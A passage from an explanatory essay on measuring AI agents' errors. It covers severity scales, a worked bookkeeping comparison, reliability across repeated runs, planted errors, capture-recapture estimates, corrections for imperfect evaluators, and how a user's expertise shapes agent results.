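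None of these benchmarks measures repair time, so it is unclear how far the 42 minutes has fallen. Their results do suggest reporting repair time differently. When every attempt needs work, as in METR's study, the average describes a typical attempt. If half of the attempts need no repair and the other half need an hour each, the average is 30 minutes, which describes none of them. In that case, it is better to report the share of tasks that needed no repair and the average repair time for the rest.

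### Rules for hard cases

Translators have had to settle many of the same questions about what to count, and many of them log errors with a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or translation according to the specifications. It calls a suspected error an "issue" until a human evaluator confirms it. The same distinction is useful for agents, where anything an outsider reports stays an issue until a specialist confirms it.

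When one cause has many symptoms, the evaluator should count the cause once and note how many places it affected. MQM allows a reduced count for an identical error that recurs, but matching identical errors is not enough, because one wrong exchange rate can produce nine different wrong totals. This rule is especially important when comparing domains. An accountant will trace the nine totals to the exchange rate. A lawyer who misses the connection may log nine errors, which makes the agent look worse at bookkeeping. A specialist in each domain should therefore group the symptoms after the evaluators have finished. If the agent makes the same mistake in two separate tasks, the mistake counts twice.

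Errors that the agent fixes itself do not count if they leave no trace in the delivered work or anywhere else. They still belong in the log because they take up time. If an agent emails a client the wrong invoice and then sends the right one, the error counts because the client received the wrong invoice.

A change is a matter of taste if a competent specialist would have accepted the work without it. To separate these changes from corrections, the evaluator should fix the errors first, save a copy, and then polish the wording. A program can compare the delivered version with the corrected copy and with the polished version.

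Users also change their minds, so it is fairest to judge the agent's work against the instructions in force when it did the work. Evaluators therefore need to keep a dated copy of those instructions. If the user asks for euros after the agent has finished in pounds, using pounds was not an error, but converting only half the figures afterwards would be. Requirements that the user never stated are harder to classify. Failing to meet one is an error if any competent specialist would have met it or asked about it. Otherwise, the user's later request counts as a change of mind.

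Missing work is easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to correct. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge an AI system's answers about the scientists' own papers. One answer accurately described how a microphone array was tested but left out the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. To catch such gaps, someone who knows the domain should list what the work must contain before the agent starts. Each missing item then counts as one error.

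Martin-Boyle and colleagues also gave ten scientists a checklist of 20 kinds of error. The checklist seemed to help them notice some errors they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study was small and did not measure detection rates, but it is a reason to give evaluators equally detailed checklists in both domains. If evaluators have a checklist only for the contracts, they may find more errors there because of the checklist.

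Even with these rules, two careful people will log the same work differently. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) report in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* that trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language, not poor training, and say that agreement improves on larger samples. In their view, error counts cannot give a reliable score for a sample shorter than about a page, unless the sample is the whole text. A difference of one or two errors on a single short task therefore means very little.

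### A severity scale

A short scale is enough for most purposes. The scale below follows the definitions in the European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), which its translation service uses. The MQM weights are the defaults in *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM.

| Level | Meaning | Bookkeeping example | MQM weight | Parliament weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not an error | The evaluator prefers another word | 0 | 0 |
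| Minor | The work is still usable and clear | Misspelt supplier's name | 1 | 50 |
| Major | The work is harder to use or understand | Missing list of unpaid invoices | 5 | 150 |
| Critical | The work is unfit for use | Bank loan recorded as sales | 25 | 1,500 |

Weights combine all the errors into one score, but choosing them is a matter of judgement. With the MQM weights, ten minor errors score 10, the same as two major ones. With the Parliament's weights, the ten minor errors score 500 and the two major ones 300. It is therefore best to report the number of errors at each level alongside any weighted score. When measuring the share of tasks with a serious error, evaluators can count both major and critical errors as serious. If an error's level is hard to decide, they can use Cognition's idea of a blocker and count the error as serious if a specialist would refuse to accept the work until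 someone fixed it.

### One task, two agents

Suppose an accountant asks two agents to reconcile a small company's bank statement with its books and write a report for the owner, including a list of unpaid invoices. Each agent works for 30 minutes and delivers 1,000 words. This is the accountant's log, with invented entries:

| Agent | What happened | Logged as | Words changed | Minutes to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
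| A | Misspelt a supplier's name in 12 places | One minor error | 12 | 2 |
| A | Put a £15 bank charge under the wrong heading | One minor error | 2 | 4 |
| A | Gave the wrong month in the title | One minor error | 1 | 1 |
| A | Accountant interrupted to ask for weekly totals | Intervention, change of mind | – | – |
| A | Accountant rewrote the opening in a warmer tone | Change of taste | 60 | 5 |
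| B | Entered a payment twice, then deleted the duplicate | Error fixed by the agent | 0 | 0 |
| B | Recorded a £40,000 bank loan as sales | One critical error | 8 | 50 |
| B | Left out the list of unpaid invoices | One major error | 30 added | 15 |

Leaving out the change of taste, the seven measures give these results:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 | 2 | B |
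| Serious error in the task | No | Yes | A |
| Corrections | 3 | 2 | B |
| Interventions per hour | 2 | 0 | B |
| Edit rate | 1.5% | 3.8% | A |
| Repair time | 7 minutes | 65 minutes | A |
| Share of output kept | 98.5% | 99.2% | B |

Agent B scores better than agent A on four of the seven measures, although its report would have badly overstated the company's sales to the owner. B has the better intervention rate only because the accountant changed their mind while A was working. More of B's output survives correction, partly because adding a missing list removes none of the agent's words.

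The counting rules affect the ranking too. If the accountant had counted all 12 misspellings, A would have 14 errors to B's 2. Including the rewritten opening would raise A's edit rate to 7.5%, and B would win on that measure as well. An evaluator who knew no bookkeeping might miss the loan, which would cut B's logged repair time from 65 minutes to 15.

For most purposes, the share of tasks with a serious error and the repair time are the two most useful measures. They are closest to what the user cares about, and neither depends much on whether the evaluator counts small errors separately or together.

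### Why one run per task is not enough

Agent B might have recorded the loan correctly if the accountant had run it again. An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another with the same instructions, so a single run does not show how often it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures for them.

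Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost. For results, they calculate

> outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs in both bookkeeping and law. In bookkeeping it always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, so every task has a success rate of 0 or 1 and consistency is 1. In law it fails each contract in one run out of five, so consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With one run per task, an evaluator would see about 80% success in both domains. But an accountant could learn which bookkeeping tasks not to give the agent, while in law any contract might be wrong.

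Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, such as when a tool fails or the user words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm follows. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. They weight harms less steeply than the translators do, counting a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low-severity one.

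Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general research and file handling, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents coped well with tool failures, yet many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Recent models stated their confidence more accurately, though on GAIA their confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

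The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and several more capable models have come out since. It also shows how an evaluator's mistakes can distort these measures. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, the agents looked more overconfident, partly because errors in the answer key caused some of their correct work to be marked wrong.

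Newer models still have a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If c of n answers are correct, then

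> single-try accuracy = c ÷ n
>
> chance that k tries are all correct = ways to choose k of the c correct answers ÷ ways to choose k of all n answers

A model that answers correctly on five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%. The chance that four tries picked at random from those six are all correct is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to each of the four variants, 16 in a row, the average fell to 85.8%. The stricter measure also widened the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

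These results do not apply directly to agents, because the models answered in one step without tools. The questions were also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong during development. People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly.

Estimating an agent's consistency by multiplying its single-try accuracy can give a figure that is far too low. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8% single-try accuracy would have produced 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. How errors cluster differs between agents and probably between domains, so evaluators have to measure it by repeating tasks.

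Adding tasks makes an average error rate more precise than repeating runs does, so evaluators don't need to repeat every task. An evaluator could run 20 tasks from each of the two domains five times, giving 200 pieces of work to check, and report the share of tasks on which all five runs were free of serious errors. A few of the repeats should use reworded instructions to test robustness, and these should be logged separately. Evaluators should check the repeats in separate rounds, as the maintainers did for METR.

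## Estimating the errors an evaluator missed

Estimating how many errors an evaluator missed requires information beyond the evaluator's own count. This information can come from errors planted in the work, a second reviewer, or a specialist who re-checks a sample.

### Planted errors

In the 1970s, programmers began planting known bugs in their code to see how many a tester would find. They took the idea from air defence, where radar systems showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and record how many they noticed.

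To test the accountant, a lawyer adds 20 errors to contracts the agent has drafted and keeps a list of them. The accountant checks the contracts in the usual way. The lawyer then counts how many of the 20 the accountant found, and removes the rest so that they never reach a client. Two divisions give the estimate:

> detection rate = planted errors found ÷ errors planted
>
> estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ detection rate

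If the accountant finds 6 of the 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 30%. If they also find 6 real errors, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 real errors, 14 of them unnoticed. In the bookkeeping, the accountant might find 16 of 20 planted errors and 16 real ones, so the estimated total is 20 real errors in both domains.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% range for a detection rate of 6 out of 20 is about 15% to 52%, which implies between 12 and 41 real errors. With 100 planted errors and the same detection rate, the range would be 15 to 27 real errors. Both ranges ignore the fact that the evaluator could by chance have found four or eight real errors instead of six, so the true uncertainty is larger.

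The method assumes that the evaluator checks as carefully as usual. An evaluator who knows about the planted errors may search harder, and one who finds a mistake on every page will soon guess that some were planted. It is therefore better to spread a few planted errors over many tasks than to put many into one.

In a study by Dong and colleagues, 12 experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Correct ratings outnumbered planted errors by about three to one, so roughly four in ten of their objections were mistaken. Both percentages depend on what counts as an objection. The researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 on a five-point agreement scale, and counting a 3 as well could only have raised both figures. Stricter evaluators also raise both, so a detection rate means little without the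 false-alarm rate.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Dividing by the detection rate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as the agent's own. This is the weakest assumption, because detection varies so much with the kind of error. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% that were three points off and 55% that were four points off. They also caught more of the overly generous ratings (51%) than of the overly harsh ones (40%).

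Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found an even larger difference when they asked 21 people to review an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Six people noticed when the advice broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed when it contradicted its own source. The researchers used only broken requirements in their main experiment, because an error that almost nobody finds is no use for studying what makes people more or less careful. But if an agent mostly misreports its sources, a detection rate based on broken requirements would overstate the share of errors its evaluator catches several times over.

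Real errors may be harder to find than inserted errors of the same types. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested two AI models from 2024 and early 2025 as error checkers. The models found 80% and 83% of the mistakes that radiologists had made in their daily work at a Chinese hospital, but 93% and 94% of the mistakes that researchers had inserted into English reports. Part of the gap arises because the inserted errors included fewer omissions, which the models often missed. Reweighting the results for inserted errors to match the mix of error types in the real reports lowers them to 88% or 89%. The remaining gap of five to nine points could come from the language, the hospital or the way the errors arose.

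An agent's errors also tend to be consistent with the rest of its work. If an agent records a bank loan as sales, it will carry the mistake through to the profit figure, the tax estimate and the covering note. If someone plants the same error by editing one line, a total no longer adds up, and the evaluator can find the error without understanding loans. The person planting errors should therefore also change everything that depends on them.

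Test designers also tend to leave out the errors that matter most in an unfamiliar domain. Dong and colleagues excluded any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video. One video turned out to contain a real error of that kind, in which the narrator said DNA is copied in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

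One safeguard is to compare planted errors with the mistakes AI systems make. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, had ChatGPT-4o grade the exercises they planned to use and checked that its errors followed patterns similar to those of the planted ones. Reusing real errors is better still. A specialist can collect mistakes the agent made on earlier tasks, put them back into corrected versions of that work, and report the detection rate for each type. This collection is still incomplete, since it contains only errors a specialist could find.

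### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the missed errors without planting any. Suppose reviewers A and B check the same contracts separately. A finds 20 errors, B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B has found half of A's errors, which suggests that B finds about half of all errors. B's 15 finds would then be half of a total of 30. In general,

> estimated errors = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

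Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, and they both missed an estimated 5 others. A found 10 of the 15 errors that B found, so A's estimated detection rate is 67%.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) recounts that Petersen devised it in 1896 to count migrating fish and that Lincoln independently devised it in 1930 to count wildfowl. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then count the marked animals in a second catch. Software engineers have applied the method to code and design documents since the early 1990s, treating each inspector's findings as a catch and each defect as an animal.

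*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes the formula's assumptions. Both reviewers must face the same set of errors, which is easy to arrange by giving them the same version of the work. They must also search independently, without comparing notes. One reviewer can be better than the other, but all errors must be equally easy to find, which is rarely true.

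The invented numbers below show what happens when some errors are hard for both reviewers to find. Reviewer A finds 80% of the easy errors and about 13% of the hard ones, while reviewer B finds 60% of the easy errors and about 10% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A finds | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| B finds | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Both find (on average) | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

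The totals are again 20, 15 and 10, so the formula again estimates 30 errors, 5 of them missed. But the agent made 50 errors, and the reviewers missed 25. Almost all the errors both reviewers found are easy ones, which makes both look more thorough than they are. The formula gives the right answers, 20 and 30, when applied to each column separately, but in practice nobody knows in advance which errors are hard.

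Real inspections show the same bias. Briand and colleagues compared estimates from several such formulas with the number of defects in real requirements documents. The formulas tended to underestimate the number, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults.

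Briand and colleagues recommend an alternative called the jackknife, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. For k reviewers, its simplest version is

> estimated errors = errors found + errors only one reviewer found × (k − 1) ÷ k

With A and B this gives 25 + 15 × ½ = 32.5, which is still far below 50. The jackknife needs more reviewers to work well.

The bias is likely to be worst in the unfamiliar domain, where an evaluator most needs an estimate. Two accountants who check a contract will both catch the wrong dates and miss the unenforceable clause, and their agreement will make the review look nearly complete. Two lawyers would give a better estimate. An AI reviewer can also help by having different blind spots. In Dong and colleagues' study, the AI judge flagged the DNA error that all 12 experts had accepted. However, a reviewer built on the same model as the agent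 may share the agent's blind spots.

Other problems push the estimate up. If A looks mainly at figures and B at legal wording, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. Ecologists call this the problem of ghosts. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, a mistake in reading an animal's DNA creates an individual that nobody ever catches again, so the population looks too large. If three of A's 20 finds and two of B's 15 were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 30 to 17 × 13 ÷ 10, or about 22, which would mean the reviewers missed only about two errors. This is another reason to have a specialist confirm each find before calculating the estimate.

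When the counts are small, a slight change in the number of errors the reviewers both found can change the estimate a lot. In the first example, they would have missed an estimated 2 errors if they had 12 in common, but more than 10 if they had 8 in common. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether two differently worded comments describe the same error. If the reviewers have no errors in common, the estimate is infinite. Chapman's version of the formula avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end, which gives (21 × 16 ÷ 11) − 1 = 29.5 for the first example.

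### Re-checking a random sample

The most direct method is to have a specialist re-check some of the work. The sample must include tasks that the evaluator passed, since those contain the missed errors. Suppose the accountant checks 100 contracts, flags 12 as containing an error and passes 88. A lawyer re-checks all 12 flagged contracts and finds errors in 8. The lawyer also re-checks a random sample of 22 of the 88 passed contracts and finds errors in 5.

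> missed = share of re-checked passes with an error × tasks passed = (5 ÷ 22) × 88 = 20

The agent therefore made an error in about 28 of the 100 contracts, and the accountant caught 8 of them, a detection rate of about 29%. The lawyer read only 34 contracts instead of 100, but the estimate has a wide margin of error. A result of 5 out of 22 is consistent with about 9 to 38 missed contracts.

If the specialist is right, this method needs no assumptions about planted errors or reviewers' blind spots. But radiologists in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' study found only 78% to 80% of the errors in reports from their own field. If the lawyer is no better than that, the true number of faulty contracts is higher than 28. Two lawyers who both checked the sample, and discussed any contract they disagreed on, would catch some of the errors that one alone would miss.

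The specialist should not see the evaluator's marks before making their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people labelled product recommendations to test an AI judge's accuracy, but the labelling form showed them the judge's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the labels towards the verdict, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

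A human baseline is useful here too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-written drafts of notes for patients leaving hospital. The auditors found six omissions and one invented detail. They also checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 58% of those notes left out the same item, so the AI's omissions may not have been errors.

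### Correcting the flagged rate

Once an evaluator knows their detection and false-alarm rates, they can correct the results for a whole batch of tasks without re-checking it. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening tests. It starts from the fact that a flagged task either contains an error the evaluator caught or is a false alarm:

> flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

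Solving for the true rate gives

> true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Researchers now use the same correction for AI models that grade other models' work, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly that the correction works only if the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. If an evaluator flags faulty and correct work equally often, the number of flags gives no information about how much of the work is faulty.

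Suppose the accountant flags 24% of the bookkeeping tasks and 12% of the contracts. The detection rate is 80% for bookkeeping and 30% for contracts, and the false-alarm rate is 5% for both.

> bookkeeping: (24% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 19 ÷ 75 ≈ 25%
>
> contracts: (12% − 5%) ÷ (30% − 5%) = 7 ÷ 25 = 28%

The agent looked twice as reliable with contracts, but after the correction it is slightly less reliable there. This conclusion depends heavily on the 30% detection rate. If the accountant's detection rate for contracts were 25%, the corrected error rate would be 35%, and if it were 40%, the corrected error rate would be 20%. The ranking of the two domains flips at a detection rate of about 33%, so guessing the detection rate effectively means guessing which domain the agent is more reliable in.

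The false-alarm rate matters just as much. People working outside their field probably raise more false alarms, so assuming 5% for both domains is risky. The table gives the corrected error rate for contracts, again with 12% flagged.

| False-alarm rate | 25% detection | 30% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43% | 36% | 26% |
| 5% | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 13% | 10% | 7% |

The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. That difference is 75 points for bookkeeping and 25 for contracts, so a one-point change in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by 1.3 points in bookkeeping and by 4 in contracts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the result becomes unstable when the difference is small.

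If the accountant had checked 100 tasks, 20 planted errors and 100 pieces of correct work in each domain, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way for bookkeeping and 36 for contracts. Even with 400 tasks, 150 planted errors and 400 pieces of correct work, the margin for contracts would be about 16 points. The correction can remove a weak evaluator's bias but cannot replace the information they failed to collect, so past a certain point it is cheaper to have a lawyer check the contracts.

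*Catching One in Five* (2026) applied the formula to an automated judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the formula returned an error rate of zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The paper also notes that its detection rate came from counting types of defect, while the judge flagged individual turns in a conversation. The detection rate and the flags need to be counted in the same unit. For example, a detection rate per error can't be applied directly to the share of tasks flagged, because a task with three errors gives the evaluator three chances to flag it.

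*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the judge's false-alarm rate for one set of films from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative rate means that the evaluator flagged fewer tasks than false alarms alone should have produced. The usual cause is a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate, and setting the negative rate to zero does not make it evidence that the agent made no errors.

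*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the uncertainty better. The researchers used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. They tested it on 164 labelled pairs, and it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the papers and both of the classifier's accuracy rates, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. An evaluator comparing two domains can do the same by redrawing the tasks, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The researchers caution that the method assumes the same accuracy rates for all 65,704 pairs. An accountant using it would similarly be assuming that they check long contracts as accurately as short ones.

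### How much detection differs between specialists and others

Zhou, Wei and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. They gave eight people the same 200 radiology reports, 100 with no errors and 100 with a total of 120 errors. The table shows the average for the two people in each group.

| Readers | All errors found | Omissions found | Location errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
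| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 93% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 88% | 1% |
| Other physicians | 66% | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 20% | 48% | 17% |

People further from the field missed more errors and objected to more correct reports. Distance from the field mattered most for omissions. Physicians from other specialties did as well as junior radiologists on errors about location in the body, perhaps because such errors often contradict something else in the report.

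The correction divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which falls from 78 percentage points for senior radiologists to 21 for non-physicians. This comparison is rough because the study measured detection per error, and the averages are imprecise because each group had only two people. One non-physician found 46% of the errors and the other 30%, a wider gap than the one between radiologists and other physicians.

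People, not an AI system, made these errors, and the researchers excluded any that a reader could confirm only by looking at the scan. Both choices limit how far the results apply to agents. Excluding those errors probably also makes the specialists' advantage look smaller than it is, because radiologists are trained to read scans.

Experiments with AI errors have mostly measured whether people follow wrong advice, which depends on more than spotting the error. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Some estimates were deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with correct estimates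 and 45.3% with wrong ones. For trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Their odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the early-stage group's.

More experienced readers have not always been so resistant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have taught even the experts to rely on the system. The radiologists also had to interpret real images, while the trainees read written findings. Specialists may therefore catch fewer errors from a system they have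 learned to trust than they would in a test that uses text or an unfamiliar system.

Smaller studies mostly show the same pattern. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, neurologists who did not specialise in nerve disorders changed 21.8% of their answers after seeing ChatGPT-4o's, compared with 9.1% for specialists. The non-specialists' accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, so most of the changes either made no difference or cancelled out. In the hospital audit, the least experienced of the six physicians was the only one who did not remove the single invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. In the comments Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared on the incomplete answer about the microphone array, a model developer and the scientist both noticed the gap, but only the scientist saw that the sequence of tests was wrong.

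Knowledge helps people catch errors only if they use it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database at the French business school HEC Paris that lists more than 1,400 court cases involving AI errors. Some of the filings came from people representing themselves, but others came from lawyers, who could have looked up the cases they cited. The database covers only errors that came to light, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate for either group. The article also reports an experiment in which students checked ChatGPT's summaries more after hearing that it often summarises sources badly. A similar warning about mathematics had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted ChatGPT with mathematics.

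### Noticing an error and acting on it

Evaluators can notice a much higher share of errors than they report or correct. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people who reviewed an AI assistant's advice named the broken requirement in 30% to 38% of faulty answers, but had noticed or suspected a problem in 63% to 73%. The estimated number of errors can differ by a factor of two depending on which figure an evaluator uses as the detection rate.

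Participants also spent less time reviewing an answer, and more often accepted faulty advice unchanged, when the assistant asked clarifying questions before answering. They were especially likely to accept an error on a topic it had asked about. The detection rate therefore depends on both the evaluator and the agent, and an evaluator who switches to an agent that seems more attentive should measure it again.

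Goulas and colleagues isolated the willingness to act on an error by making the error obvious. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers to an exercise, each marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had, then asked what grade the work deserved.

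When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade, nearly half the original three-point error, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. The AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. Without this adjustment, the increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. That estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points, but an analysis of both groups together confirmed that the label had a larger effect when the grade was too harsh.

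In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness as competence. The teachers' ratings support this only in part, because they rated the AI less able than the human grader in both cases, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. The effect was concentrated among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the groups' margins of error overlap, so these differences are uncertain. Teachers may defer more or less in real grading, where they have no list of correct answers and must work them out themselves.

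People can also give up a correct judgement. Scientific American describes a simulated drone mission in which participants decided whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters. Their first answers were mostly accurate, but they usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed, even though its feedback was random.

However, an evaluator who changes nothing has not always failed to act. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's rating was a planted error, and in 17% where it was correct. They had rated the videos before they saw the AI's scores, so an expert who recognised a planted error had good reason to leave their own rating alone. About a sixth of the revisions they made in response to planted errors moved towards the wrong score. In agent work, by contrast, an error stays in the contract until someone changes it.

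Evaluators should therefore keep separate counts of the errors they noticed, suspected and corrected, and divide each count only by a rate measured in the same way. If the accountant fixed four of the six errors they found in the contracts, dividing four by the 30% detection rate would give an estimate of about 13 errors instead of 20.

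## How the user's knowledge changes the agent's results

Planted errors and second reviewers can help measure how many errors an evaluator missed in an agent's finished work. But the evaluator has often also influenced that work by writing the instructions and redirecting the agent while it was running. If an accountant gets worse contracts out of an agent than a lawyer would, the agent will look weak at law even to a reviewer who finds every error.

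Many people, like the accountant, use AI for tasks outside their own occupation. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which such tasks made up 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work.

### What a knowledgeable user does differently

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but wants a script that reconciles accounts. The accountant can tell the agent exactly which rules the script must enforce. Someone who knew less about accounting would leave out some of the rules, and the agent would have to guess them.

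Knowledge also helps the user choose checks. An agent will run almost any check on request, but the user has to know which one would expose a mistake. The accountant might ask the agent to compare the result with last month's closing balances, while a novice would ask it to double-check everything.

The accountant can also redirect the agent sooner, which matters because an agent builds on its own mistakes. If it chooses the wrong way to match payments in the second of twelve steps, the remaining ten may need redoing. Someone who spots the problem in the agent's plan can fix it with one message. When the script fails at month-end, the accountant may know that late-clearing payments are the likely cause, while a novice can only report that the total is wrong and ask the agent to try again.

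Teams in a data science competition described similar differences in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026). Some used their knowledge of the field to add information that an agent could not have worked out from the data. Several said that accepting the agents' proposals uncritically lowered their scores, because agents often suggested complicated ways of preparing the data that did worse when the teams tested them. These are the teams' own explanations, and people may overrate their own contribution to a good result.

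### Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions

Anthropic studied the effect of expertise in about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript in place of the researchers and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating applies to the task, not the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, and an accountant who cannot write Python counts as an expert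 when using it to reconcile accounts.

The model also classified how each session ended. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

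Experts may choose different tasks from novices, so the researchers compared only sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, range of estimated value and the user's broad occupational group (software or other). They estimated value from what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Comparing within months matters because usage was changing quickly. For example, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months.

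| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

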